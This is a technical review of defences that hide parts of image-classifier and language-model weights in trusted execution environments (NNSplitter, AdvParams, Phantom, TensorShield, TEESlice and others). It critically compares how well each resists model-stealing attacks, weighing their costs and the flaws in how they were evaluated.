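An attacker can't feasibly guess all the positions at once, since there are roughly 2^4600 ways to choose 275 weights out of 11.17 million. But he may not have to, because each weight he corrects removes some of the damage, and he can use any clue in the weights themselves.

Using a single constant creates this weakness but saves very little storage. The NNSplitter paper gives an example in which 300 changed weights require 301 secrets, instead of the 600 needed to store each original value, and describes this as nearly halving the storage. For ResNet18, though, storing a 4-byte value with each position would take 1,925 bytes instead of 829, a difference of about 0.01% of a 10 MB secure memory.

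The mask also helps spread the changes across layers, because c is an average of the layers' medians and eligible weights therefore exist throughout the network. The designers found that spreading the changes made them harder to repair by training. But a developer could spread changes over many layers without restricting them to weights near zero.

A developer has enough room in the TEE to hide values as well. *ProDiF* (2025) alters the filters that would be most useful for transferring a stolen model to other tasks, and keeps their true weights in the TEE. It reduced this transferability by 74.65%. Storing one complete filter from each of ResNet18's 17 main convolutions would take about 122 KB, far more than 829 bytes but only about 1% of 10 MB. An attacker who located such filters would still have to replace thousands of weights, although a public model might provide good estimates for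 many of them.

### Following the gradient: AdvParams

The idea of corrupting a handful of weights is older than NNSplitter. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, used the gradient directly. Their method selects some layers at random and runs 300 labelled images through the network. In one layer at a time, it finds the weight with the largest absolute gradient and moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

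```
change = 0.07 · sign(∂L/∂w) · (layer's largest weight − its smallest)
```

It then recalculates the gradients and repeats the step until the loss passes a threshold of 12 or 15. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so by that point the altered network assigns high probability to wrong classes. The method keeps the altered weights within the normal range of their layer to make them inconspicuous.

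The gradient is a sensible score because the initial change is the same size for every weight in a layer. Under the straight-line approximation, changing the weight with the largest gradient therefore does the most damage.

On CIFAR-10, changing only 47 of a small ResNet's 850,864 weights reduced its accuracy from 92.02% to 10.86%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, changing 48 of AlexNet's 23.4 million weights reduced its accuracy from 94.85% to 6.94%.

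AdvParams needs no TEE, which Xue and colleagues count as an advantage. The secret key lists the position and size of each change, and an authorised user subtracts the changes to restore the model. This works as a licence check against people without the key, but it does not protect the model from the customer, because the full restored weights are in ordinary memory. NNSplitter avoids this by correcting the outputs without ever restoring the weights outside the TEE.

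The method is also partly reversible, because it always picks the weight with the steepest gradient. Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the procedure, uses it to find likely weights in the altered model, and removes the estimated changes. Without the key, the attacker reached 62.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a gain of 51 points, and recovered between 57% and 65% of the lost accuracy across the three datasets. Xue and colleagues call this result robust, but so large a recovery suggests that the positions are not very well hidden.

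Ordinary fine-tuning was less effective. With 10% of the test images and 100 passes through them, the attacker reached 43.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was still rising when training ended, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST, where it went from 44.02% to 51.14% in the last ten passes. *NNSplitter* cites the risk of attackers tracing changes through gradients as a reason for optimising all the changes together instead of picking weights one by one.

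### Adding false layers: Phantom

Phantom, by Bai and colleagues, applies the idea of a misleading copy to whole layers. It leaves every original weight unchanged and adds small convolutional layers that spoil the output. The developer uses a reinforcement-learning search to choose where to add these layers and how large to make their filters, then trains only the new layers to maximise the loss.

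The secret is a key that marks which layers are false. The GPU computes both the real and the false paths. The TEE, which also runs the ReLU layers, uses the key to pick the real result. It always processes every path, so an observer cannot infer the key from the pattern of computation.

Adding layers everywhere is slow, so Phantom first tests where they are most useful. For a network with N layers, this sensitivity analysis works as follows:

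1. Make N copies of the network, and add one convolution after a different layer in each.
2. Train each added convolution to maximise the loss.
3. Attack every copy by fine-tuning it with 10% of the training data.
4. Rank the positions by 1 divided by the accuracy the attacker regained, and use the top few.

Unlike magnitude, gradient and sensitivity, this score measures how badly the attacker does. Each position needs two rounds of training, which is feasible for a few dozen layers but not for millions of weights. Preparing a model, including the search and training, took between 18 and 38 hours on one workstation GPU.

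With false layers in only the top three positions, the unrepaired copies were about as accurate as guessing on all nine combinations of network and dataset. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the copies with 10% of the training data. Their average accuracy after fine-tuning was 8.49% or 9.23%, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step), compared with 51.32% for networks trained from random weights on the same data. In the same tests, fine-tuning at the lower rate repaired most of the damage done by NNSplitter.

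That last figure makes the others hard to take at face value. A thief who gets 9% from the obfuscated model can discard it, start from random weights, and get 51%. The 9% therefore shows that the obfuscated model is a very bad starting point, but it is weak evidence of the best a thief could do. Many results were exactly 10.00% on ten classes or 1.00% on a hundred, which is what a network would score if it gave the same answer for every image. Training had probably failed, and an attacker who noticed would try something else.

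The same problem affects the model-stealing result, an average of 6.99% after 30,000 queries. Six scores of 10% and three of 1% average 7%, so these models had learned almost nothing. An attacker who started from a public model and collected correct labels from a working device should do better than that, however good the defence. The result suggests that the attacker tested here trained from the obfuscated network or relied on its wrong answers.

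The more serious threat to Phantom is an attacker who finds and removes the false layers, which would recover the original network. Bai and colleagues estimate that trying every arrangement of 18 false layers in ResNet18 would take about 175,000 years, at 129 milliseconds per attempt, but this assumes that the layers could be almost anywhere. The faster version puts them in only three places. There are 816 ways to choose three layers out of 18, so an attacker who knows the design would have far fewer arrangements to try.

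The attacker could also compare the layers with a public model. The victim models in these experiments began as public networks trained on ImageNet, and *MirageNet* cites evidence that weights stay similar to their public versions after further training. The original layers should therefore resemble the public model's layers, while the false ones should not. Bai and colleagues do not test this attack. One passage of their paper describes masking the weights before they reach the GPU, which would block the comparison, but their fine-tuning tests assume that the attacker has the obfuscated weights.

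They do report running times, in milliseconds for a batch of 100 images. The network is a version of ResNet18 with each convolution split into two parallel branches, and the two machines use an older and a newer generation of Intel's SGX:

| Set-up | Newer SGX | Older SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network on the GPU, unprotected | 2.51 | 4.65 |
| Whole network in the TEE | 34.27 | 492.70 |
| Phantom, all layers | 37.11 | 543.05 |
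| Phantom, top three positions | 11.33 | 196.12 |

Protecting every layer with Phantom was slower than running the whole network in the TEE, which would also give better protection, so only the version with three positions is worth considering. On the newer machine, that version took a third as long as full shielding and 35% less time than the defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues, but it was 4.5 times slower than the unprotected GPU. Moving data between the GPU and the TEE accounted for 57% of its time. The newer machine has a server processor, so these figures are a poor guide to how slow it would be on a customer's phone.

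## The case for scoring weights by what their exposure gives the attacker

Phantom ranks positions by how badly an attacker does, but every position needs its own simulated attack. TensorShield, by Sun and colleagues, uses the same principle to decide which of a network's existing weights to shield, but it scores whole tensors instead of single weights. It first ranks the tensors with a score that takes little compute, so only a few attacks have to be simulated. Sun and colleagues argue that a weight's importance to the model is different from its value to an attacker.

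### Why an important weight may be worth little to a thief

An attacker who is missing a weight can substitute the public model's value or train a replacement. Exposing the weight therefore gives him only the accuracy he would still lose without it after trying both.

The first convolution of an image classifier mostly detects edges and patches of colour. An importance score may well rank it highly, because the later layers can't work without it. But any public image classifier contains a convolution that does much the same job, and the attacker can use that one instead.

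A tensor's value to a thief also depends on which other tensors he has. Suppose two tensors do overlapping jobs, and he can make up for the loss of either one by reading the other. Shielding only one then achieves nothing, although shielding both might. Scoring tensors one at a time can't detect this, so the developer has to test sets of tensors at some point.

### How little fine-tuning changes the weights

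Some of the best evidence that thieves can copy large weights from a public model comes from research on compression. In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 84 million weights, and found that most weights stayed close to their pre-trained values. Ranking the weights by magnitude therefore gives much the same order before and after fine-tuning, so a developer could predict most of the final ranking from the public model.

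Sanh and colleagues proposed movement pruning, which keeps the weights that move away from zero during fine-tuning, whatever their size. With only 3% of the weights left, it did much better than magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest weights. On SQuAD, a question-answering test where the full model scored 88.1, movement pruning scored 76.3 and magnitude pruning scored 54.5. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracies were 76.1% and 68.9%. Magnitude pruning did better when more than 70% of the weights remained.

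These experiments tested pruning, so they don't measure how much a thief gains from any weight. But they undermine the case for the Magnitude scheme. If a fine-tuned model's largest weights are mostly the public model's largest weights with nearly the same values, the scheme fills the TEE with numbers that the thief can look up in the public model.

*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) compared a vision transformer's pre-trained weights with the changes made by fine-tuning it to recognise cars, after a protective transformation of both. The changes were typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller in overall size than the pre-trained weights. Such small changes can still matter a great deal, because they are the whole difference between the car classifier and the public model, and the only part that the thief can't download.

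### From a training score to a theft score

TensorShield's score adapts one from ElasticTrainer, a system for speeding up training on small devices. Huang, Yang and Gao (2023), in *ElasticTrainer*, wanted to update only the tensors that were currently doing the most to reduce the loss. The direct way to measure this is to undo a weight's latest update and see how much the loss rises. Doing so for each of the more than 23 million weights in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, would take far too long, so they use the straight-line approximation instead:

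```
reduction_k = − Σ (∂L/∂w_i) · Δw_i      summed over the weights in tensor k
```

Here Δw_i is the recent change in weight i. If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 and training lowers it by 0.02, it contributes 0.01 to the total. Both papers omit the minus sign, but the formula needs it if Δw_i is the new value minus the old one, because training moves weights against their gradients.

Sun and colleagues see two problems with using this score for protection. A tensor that reduces the loss a lot during training may be one that the thief can also train easily. It may also do a job that the public model already does. They therefore divide the reduction by n, the number of weights in the tensor, and multiply it by a measure of how differently the two models behave:

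```
score_k = (reduction_k / n_k) × (1 − cos(A_victim, A_public))
```

Dividing by n keeps large tensors from scoring higher just because they are large. One of ResNet18's early convolutions has 36,864 weights and one of its last has 2,359,296. If every weight reduced the loss equally, ElasticTrainer would score the larger tensor 64 times higher, while TensorShield would give both the same score.

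Sun and colleagues justify the division with theoretical work suggesting that very wide networks make nearly the same decisions each time someone trains them. They infer that a thief could reproduce a large tensor by training. This argument is weak when the thief has only a few hundred labels, since a network may be reproducible with a full training set but not with 1% of one. A better reason for the division is that secure memory is scarce. Reduction per weight measures the benefit of storing each weight there, so picking the highest ratios first is a sensible way to fill the limited space.

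The A in the formula stands for an attention map from Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relied on. Grad-CAM takes the output channels of one convolution, weights each channel by how strongly the score for a class depends on it, and adds them up. The result is a coarse heat map of the image. Cosine similarity treats two heat maps as lists of numbers and compares their patterns, ignoring overall brightness. For an image divided into four regions, it works like this:

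```
victim map   [0.9, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0]

public map   [0.8, 0.2, 0.0, 0.0]    cosine 0.99    1 − cosine = 0.01
public map   [0.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.0]    cosine 0.01    1 − cosine = 0.99
```

If the Grad-CAM maps of both models highlight the same regions, the tensor's score falls almost to zero, however important the tensor is to the victim. These maps normally contain no negative values, so this factor stays between 0 and 1 and can't raise a score.

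The two adjustments can reverse a ranking completely. In this invented example, the sizes are real ones from ResNet18:

| Tensor | Weights | Loss reduction | Reduction per million weights | Cosine | TensorShield score (per million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36,864 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.20 | **0.87** |
| B | 2,359,296 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C | 36,864 | 0.10 | **2.71** | 0.98 | 0.05 |

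ElasticTrainer would rank B first and A last. Dividing by size ranks C first. But the public model already behaves like the victim model at C, so TensorShield ranks C last and shields A.

The attention factor is only a rough guide to what fine-tuning did to a tensor. A Grad-CAM map depends on the image features that earlier layers supply and on how later layers use the result. If fine-tuning changed an early convolution, the maps for later layers could change too, even where the weights stayed the same. The loss reduction also reflects only one point in training. When Huang and colleagues recalculated their scores during training, the similarity between two sets of scores had dropped to about 80% after three passes through the data. A developer who scored the tensors at a different point might shield different ones.

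### Simulating the theft

The developer can use the score to decide which tensors to shield first, but not how many to shield. ResNet50 has 214 tensors, and testing every combination would require 2^214 simulated attacks. TensorShield considers only the top-scoring tensor, the top two and so on, and looks for a small set that brings model-stealing accuracy to within one percentage point of the black-box baseline.

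For each candidate set of tensors, the developer shields the set and runs the attack, using a small sample of validation images as the attacker's queries. Training the surrogate typically takes 100 passes through the sample.

Running a hundred passes for every candidate would still be slow. Sun and colleagues noticed that the start of training usually indicates how it will end. The surrogate's loss starts low if the exposed tensors are useful, but if they are nearly useless, it starts high and falls about as fast as the loss of a surrogate built with everything shielded.

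In an example using VGG16 on CIFAR-10, shielding only the top three or five tensors left the initial loss clearly below the fully shielded level. With seven shielded, the loss still fell at a different rate from the fully shielded case over the first five passes. With nine or ten, the loss curve was close to the fully shielded one, so nine were enough. The developer then tries to shrink the selection further. On average, this method needed 10.9 passes instead of 100, or 89.1% fewer.

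This step makes TensorShield less dependent on its score. If the score ranks a useless tensor too highly, the simulated theft still succeeds, and the developer keeps adding tensors until the theft fails. A bad ranking therefore wastes secure memory, but it shouldn't weaken the protection as long as the simulated thief is a good stand-in for the real one.

### What the score saves

Sun and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16) on four image datasets. They compared TensorShield's ranking with two others, adding tensors under each until it reached the same protection target. TensorShield's ranking reached the target with 87.82% fewer weights on average than a ranking based on integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, and with 70.32% fewer than ElasticTrainer's ranking.

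The corresponding average differences were 50.60 and 17.62 percentage points of the whole model. Together, these figures imply that the gradient score shielded roughly 58% of the weights, ElasticTrainer's score 25%, and TensorShield's 7%. The savings were greatest on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each. This fits the theory, because a public model already contains more of what an easy task requires.

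For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield shielded about 8% of the weights. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 3.6 MB, more than the 0.78 MB for the Magnitude scheme's 1% but well below 10 MB. When the TEE holds a whole tensor, it needs no list of positions, just as when it holds a whole layer.

Shielding the deepest layers, as DarkneTZ does, worked much worse on the same network. Four deep layers contained over 85% of the weights, yet a thief could still exploit the rest. TensorShield selected tensors from both early and late parts of the network. In this case at least, the choice of weights to hide mattered much more than the number hidden.

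TensorShield left out five of the tensors that ElasticTrainer selected, three because the public model had similar attention and two because they were very large. In ResNet18, a couple of the last convolutions hold a large share of all the weights, so dividing by size could account for much of the saving. A comparison that used the size adjustment without Grad-CAM would show how much the attention maps add.

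Averaged over the tests, model-stealing accuracy was 1.03 times the black-box baseline, compared with 4.57 times in earlier tests by Li and colleagues that left every weight exposed. But TensorShield adds tensors to the shielded set until the simulated attack comes within one percentage point of the baseline. With a baseline of 33%, a one-point margin gives a ratio of 1.03, so this result mainly shows that the search met its target. The smaller number of shielded weights is better evidence for the score.

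Shielding fewer weights also saved time. On the Hikey960, a phone development board, TensorShield ran 4.32 times faster on average than a system that keeps the whole model in the TEE. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it took 0.124 seconds per image instead of 0.299. The speedup was larger for bigger images, partly because TensorShield can move shielded tensors to the GPU in obfuscated form.

### How demanding the tests were

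The biggest weakness is that Sun and colleagues used the same attack, a standard query-based one called Knockoff Nets, to choose the tensors and to grade the result. Shielding the tensors chosen this way might not stop a thief who trains differently, for example by trying other learning rates, training only the missing tensors at first, or using unlabelled images to make better use of his few labels. A fairer test would select the tensors with one attack and grade them with several others.

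A common problem in this field is that defenders choose the attacks used to test their own defences. *PrivDNN* (2026) also protects only the neurons it identifies as essential, in this case by encrypting them, and tests that protection with its own attack to recover the model. It reports that this attack needs far fewer labelled samples than earlier weight-stealing attacks, which makes the test harder to pass, but the defenders still decide what the attacker tries.

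The limit on queries is just as important. Sun and colleagues use the same 1% cap as Zhang and colleagues, which allows the thief about 500 queries for CIFAR-100 and 50 for STL-10, or five per class in both cases. At the speed measured on the Hikey960, the CIFAR-100 queries would take about a minute. In an hour and three-quarters, the thief could label 50,000 images, as many as the victim's training set contains.

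The attacker would still have to find suitable images, which is easy for ordinary photographs but harder for, say, medical scans. If he had more labels, different tensors might be worth shielding, because a tensor he can't replace using 500 labels may be easy to replace using 10,000.

Exposed weights probably stay useful well beyond the 1% limit. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies attackers who recover a network's lower layers by measuring a chip's power consumption. They keep these layers, reset the rest and train on up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Even with data on this scale, training an equivalent model took fewer resources with the recovered layers than from scratch. These attackers didn't start from a public model, so the benefit might be smaller for the thief that TensorShield assumes.

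The victim models were rather weak. Unprotected, the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 reached 60.72%, compared with 81.63% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A thief has less to gain from a weaker victim, so it is easier to keep him near the baseline. The training may also have moved the weights unusually far from their public values. Huang and colleagues defend the straight-line approximation by arguing that fine-tuning usually uses learning rates of 0.0001 or less. Sun and colleagues started at 0.1, where the approximation is less reliable and the public model may be a poorer source of replacements.

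Some of TensorShield's speed comes from choices that the stealing test doesn't cover. TensorShield masks only the data that would help an attacker work out which images were in the training set. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it masked nothing. An attacker could then observe what enters and leaves the TEE around a shielded convolution and try to solve for its weights, as with an unmasked layer under the Magnitude scheme. For larger images, the protection depends partly on obfuscating tensors outside the TEE. *MirageNet* warns that attackers can use the similarity between public and private weights to undo some kinds of obfuscation with simple linear transformations. Either weakness could defeat the protection, however well the shielded tensors were chosen.

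No independent team appears to have re-tested how TensorShield selects weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) cites TensorShield but studies precomputed masks rather than the choice of weights. Until someone tries other attacks and larger query budgets, the claim of nearly black-box protection rests on the designers' own tests of convolutional networks. They defend this focus by citing a survey of 16,500 Android apps in which 87.7% of the models were convolutional, and leave language models to future work.

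### Could the same idea rank single weights?

A developer who wants to shield single weights could rank them by their change from the public model. The thief already has the public value, so the change is exactly what he lacks. No published defence appears to have tried this. Movement pruning comes closest, but its score measures something slightly different. It adds up this product over all training steps:

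```
movement = − Σ (∂L/∂w) · w
```

With small steps of plain gradient descent, and leaving aside the pruning itself, this sum is proportional to half the change in w². It is positive if the weight has grown in absolute value and negative if it has shrunk. That makes sense for pruning, since a weight on its way to zero is a good one to delete. A thief, however, misses a weight that has shrunk as much as one that has grown. Three invented weights show the difference:

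| Public value | Victim value | Magnitude | Movement, ½(victim² − public²) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.802 | **0.802** | 0.0016 | 0.002 |
| 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.120 | **0.0070** | 0.100 |
| 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −0.0500 | **0.200** |

The magnitude scheme would shield the first weight, which the thief can copy almost exactly, and the movement scheme would shield the second. Shielding the third would leave the thief with the largest error, but the movement scheme ranks it last.

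Change alone isn't a complete score either, because some large changes barely affect the loss. Multiplying the change by the gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the loss rises if the thief uses the public value. But gradients are close to zero at the end of training, so the developer would probably also need to measure curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. Neither estimate accounts for the thief retraining the model. Only a simulated theft does, and running one is practical for a few sets of weights but not for each weight separately.

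Scattered weights would also bring back the problems of the Magnitude scheme, which needs lists of positions and irregular memory access. Huang and colleagues chose tensors because they found single weights too awkward for standard software to handle efficiently and layers too coarse, since a layer can mix important and unimportant weights.

Developers can avoid the comparison with public values by keeping the changes separate from the start. Many large models are fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, small matrices that hold the changes while the public weights stay fixed. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks these adapters by their effect on model stealing, adding random noise during training to test each one's sensitivity. It shields only the most sensitive adapters and compresses them. The thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with every adapter shielded, and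 the TEE needed a quarter of the memory that earlier methods used. An adapter contains nothing that the thief can copy from the public model, so developers only have to find the ones he can't easily retrain.

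## The case against choosing weights after training

AegisGuard keeps the private changes apart from the public weights, but it still ranks the adapters and leaves the less sensitive ones exposed. Zhang and colleagues object to exposing anything that private data has shaped. They argue that choosing what to hide after training is too late, because by then private information may be anywhere in the network. In their scheme, TEESlice, the developer decides before training which weights will be public and never changes those weights.

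### Why a ranking can't isolate the private part

Fine-tuning starts from a public model and adjusts its weights to fit the private data. Unless the developer freezes some layers, almost every weight moves at least slightly:

```
victim_i = public_i + change_i      for every weight i
```

A thief who reads an exposed weight can subtract its public value to get the change made by training on the private data. If the Magnitude scheme shields 1% of ResNet18's weights, he gets about 11.06 million of the 11.17 million changes. A better importance score would alter which changes he gets, but he would still get most of them. In support, Zhang and colleagues cite their benchmark of older schemes, in which the share of weights that needed shielding varied unpredictably between models and datasets.

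The argument shows that exposed weights contain private information, but not that a thief can do much with it. Even a tiny change to a weight that hardly affects the output counts as private information, though it may be worthless to the thief. But if several parts of a network have learned the same thing, hiding one of them achieves little. So the argument rules out a guarantee for any scheme that exposes fine-tuned weights, though such a scheme could still work well in practice. Only experiments can show how much a given selection leaks.

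### How TEESlice divides the model

TEESlice leaves the weights of a public model, called the backbone, unchanged. The developer adds small private layers, called slices, beside the backbone and trains only those. Each slice transforms the output of one backbone layer and feeds the result into a nearby later layer along with the backbone's signal. A slice is about one-eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it feeds into.

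An earlier system, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but put private weights only at the end of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 34% on average. Slices throughout the network can adjust the backbone's features at every stage, which a private last layer cannot do.

The developer starts with far more slices than the TEE can run and removes most of them:

1. Connect every pair of backbone layers that are less than three layers apart, and give each slice an importance scalar α that multiplies its output.
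2. Train the slices and the scalars together, with a penalty for complexity as well as for wrong answers.
3. Delete every slice whose α is below 0.05.
4. Measure the accuracy. If it is above 99% of the victim model's accuracy, save this version and delete the few slices with the lowest α. Otherwise, delete nothing.
5. Train again and return to step 4, for a fixed number of rounds.

If the victim model is 80% accurate, for example, the floor is 79.2%. A version at 79.8% loses more slices, while one at 78.9% gets more training without losing any.

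The TEE runs the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, such as ReLU. The GPU runs the backbone's convolutions on inputs that the TEE has masked so that an observer can't solve for the slices.

TEESlice also uses an importance score, α, but it deletes low-scoring slices, whereas the other schemes expose low-scoring weights. Scoring a useful slice too low reduces the model's accuracy, and scoring a useless one too high gives the TEE unnecessary work, but neither error reveals a private weight to the attacker. TensorShield can also tolerate a bad ranking, but only if its simulated attacker is as capable as the real one.

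The layout of the slices depends on private data, because pruning determined which slices to keep. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the layout. Knowing it gave the attacker no consistent advantage over knowing only the backbone.

### How close it comes to the black-box baseline

Across three networks and four datasets, model-stealing accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, compared with 3.76 times for the best of the older schemes. These are the results for ResNet18:

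| Dataset | Stealing, no shield | Stealing, TEESlice | Stealing, black-box | Victim's own accuracy | TEESlice model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 31.40% | 19.88% | 95.47% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 10.90% | 15.41% | 79.94% | 76.79% |
| STL-10 | 87.45% | 29.19% | 21.66% | 87.51% | 86.22% |
| UTKFace | 90.78% | 51.95% | 45.41% | 86.97% | 88.24% |

The average is above 1 even though the exposed weights contain nothing private, most likely because the two attacks start from different networks. Against TEESlice, the attacker trains a copy of the backbone with slices, while in the black-box case he trains a public version of the victim's original architecture. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker the original architecture against TEESlice. For ResNet18 on STL-10, he then reached 32.86%, compared with 21.66% in the black-box case, although both attacks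 should have started from the same public network. With only about 50 labelled images, results probably vary this much by chance or because the two protected models give slightly different labels.

The average also depends on which starting network the attacker picks. They tested three: the backbone with slices, the backbone alone and the victim's original architecture. Taking the most successful of these in each of the twelve cases raises the average from 1.23 to about 1.47. This increase isn't evidence of a leak either, since an attacker in the black-box case could also try several public networks, and the baseline doesn't allow for this. But it does mean that differences of a few tenths between defences are barely informative.

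In a more useful test on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's queries from 50 to 30,000 labelled images, going far beyond the 1% cap used to test TensorShield. The attacker's accuracy against TEESlice stayed close to the black-box result throughout, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.81). This is the result expected from the design, though it doesn't prove that the two accuracies are equal. Membership inference also did no better than guessing.

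### What it costs in accuracy and speed

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34% and describe the method as having no accuracy loss. They leave out AlexNet, whose TEESlice version was usually more accurate because the ResNet18 backbone is a better network. The same backbone also replaced VGG16, so some of those results compare two different architectures.

ResNet18 is the fairest comparison because the victim and the backbone have the same architecture. Accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, by 3.15 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Pruning should have stopped when accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 79.14%, but the published model has 76.79%, so the 1% tolerance evidently didn't hold. The paper also gives two accuracies for the unprotected ResNet18 on UTKFace, almost four points apart, which makes the small gains and losses hard to interpret. A developer would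 probably lose a few points of accuracy on a harder task.

The TEE's share of the computation averaged 4.95%, and ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on the two CIFAR datasets. Since every version used the same backbone, much of this range probably reflects the size of the network each version replaced. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, as estimated for the Magnitude scheme, it would take about one and a half times as long to do 4.95% of the computation as the GPU takes to run the whole network.

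The measured slowdown was larger. On a desktop with SGX, TEESlice's version of ResNet18 for CIFAR-100 processed 46.63 images per second, about six times faster than full shielding and six times slower than the unprotected network on the GPU. Work on the GPU took under 3% of TEESlice's running time. Computing the slices took 40%, moving data took 36%, and the non-linear layers took 21%.

The average speed-up over full shielding was 18.37 times, but the VGG16 result inflates this figure. The TEESlice version for CIFAR-10 ran 47 times faster than VGG16 running entirely inside the TEE. Much of that gain comes from switching to a smaller network, since ResNet18 runs about five times faster than VGG16 when each is entirely inside the TEE.

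### What the 2024 extension changed

Li and colleagues added ResNet34 and VGG19, bringing the total to 20 cases. Stealing accuracy rose slightly, to 1.32 times the black-box baseline, and the TEE's share of the computation fell to 3.44%. Deeper networks needed proportionally fewer slices.

They also measured secure memory. The prototype used between 31.92 and 63.79 MB, which is a lot for a phone. Only one of the 20 cases would fit in the 32 MB that Abdollahi and colleagues give for OP-TEE, and most used about 44 MB, as much as the whole of ResNet18 took in their tests. The slices are small, so most of this memory is probably working space, which a more careful implementation could reduce. On the desktop, SGX had about 93 MB available.

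A new timing separates the slowdown caused by the TEE from that caused by losing the GPU. The desktop's processor ran the unprotected ResNet18 at 79.54 images per second outside SGX, ten times faster than inside it. Moving to the GPU made it only another 3.6 times faster. Li and colleagues attribute the tenfold gap to SGX's limits on memory and processor cores. Vandenberghe and colleagues found a slowdown of under 6% in TrustZone, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the type of TEE and the software running in it.

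The largest change was a version for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. This version uses LoRA adapters as slices. The scalar α was hard to train in these models, so the developer adds up the absolute values of each adapter's weights and deletes the adapters with the smallest totals. This again selects by magnitude, but here doing so can't expose anything. This version also replaces some attention steps, which multiply two sets of input-dependent values together, with a simpler operation that the TEE can mask with little computation.

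Li and colleagues tested the adapters on vision transformers, which classify images. Relative accuracy fell by 0.235% on average, and the adapters needed only 0.089% of the whole model's computation, not counting anything else the TEE has to run. They didn't run a stealing attack on these models, but both papers report one on BART, a fairly small language model, across three text-classification tasks. The thief averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, compared with 56.05% in the black-box case and 81.46% without shielding.

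### Replies from the other side

TEESlice requires more of the developer than choosing weights after training does. The developer has to control training, have suitable data and find a public model that is close enough to the task. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary photographs and faces, where public image classifiers are a good starting point. For medical scans or industrial sensors, the backbone might extract the wrong features, and the slices that compensate for it might be too large to fit in the TEE.

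Many models are also finished before anyone thinks about protecting them. The owner may have bought the model or no longer have the training data. They could use the finished model to label new images and train slices on those labels, but they would have to repeat their testing on the new model, which would probably be less accurate. The Magnitude scheme can protect the original model directly.

TensorShield, by Sun and colleagues, has this advantage only in part. It keeps the victim model's weights, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but it needs the private dataset and the public model as well as the finished network. Its score also uses weight updates from a training epoch, so an owner who has only the final weights can't calculate the score. TensorShield avoids building a new model, but it still needs nearly everything that TEESlice needs.

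TensorShield challenges the claim that choosing weights after training cannot work. Sun and colleagues report that it gives near-black-box protection while shielding a small share of the weights, even though the remaining weights contain private information. If that result holds up, those weights leak too little to matter. The paper compares TensorShield with seven other set-ups but not with TEESlice. TensorShield's average of 1.03 times the baseline, against 1.23 for TEESlice, does not show that it protects better, because the victim models differ and TensorShield adds tensors until it reaches its target.

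### What would settle it

Defenders of choosing weights after training would have to test a selection such as TensorShield's against other attacks and much larger query budgets. If an attacker who can read the exposed weights did no better than a black-box attacker with the same labels, the private information spread throughout those weights would matter little. If the first attacker did clearly better at larger budgets, that would support Zhang and colleagues, even if the selection looked safe at 500 labels.

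TEESlice's secrecy needs less testing, since its exposed weights are already public. Its designers would have to show that it is practical for developers by running it in a phone's TEE within the usual memory limit, on tasks where no public model fits well, and comparing its accuracy and speed with TensorShield's for the same victim model. If it lost several points of accuracy or no longer fitted in secure memory, many developers would reasonably accept some leakage instead.

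## Does fine-tuning from the exposed weights recover the rest?

A developer can only decide how much leakage to accept after seeing what a thief can build from the exposed weights. The simplest attack is to guess the missing weights and train the resulting model on whatever labelled examples the thief can collect. If this restores most of the accuracy, shielding the weights gave little protection, however important they were to the victim model.

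### Why a missing weight can be easy to replace

Suppose the TEE holds a weight of 0.53, and the developer fine-tuned the victim from a public model in which the same weight is 0.50. A thief who puts zero in the gap is wrong by 0.53, and one who copies the public value is wrong by only 0.03. In a unit with three inputs, the difference looks like this:

```
x              = [ 2,     1,     3    ]
true weights   = [ 0.53, -0.10,  0.05 ]    output 1.11
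zero in gap    = [ 0,    -0.10,  0.05 ]    output 0.05
public in gap  = [ 0.50, -0.10,  0.05 ]    output 1.05
```

Replacing the missing weight with zero removes 95% of the unit's output. Using the public value instead leaves the output about 5% too low, and the network may well still give the right answer.

The thief then trains the model, and training can correct its answers without finding the number 0.53. For this input, changing the second weight from −0.10 to −0.04 would also bring the output back to 1.11. A large network has many such ways to get the right answers.

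The thief has too few labels to work out the missing weights. A label chosen from 100 classes conveys at most 6.6 bits of information, so 500 labels convey at most about 3,300 bits. If the Magnitude scheme shields 1% of ResNet18's weights, the thief is missing 111,700 of them. Most of the recovery must therefore come from the weights he already has, both the victim's and the public model's, and training mainly adjusts them to work together.

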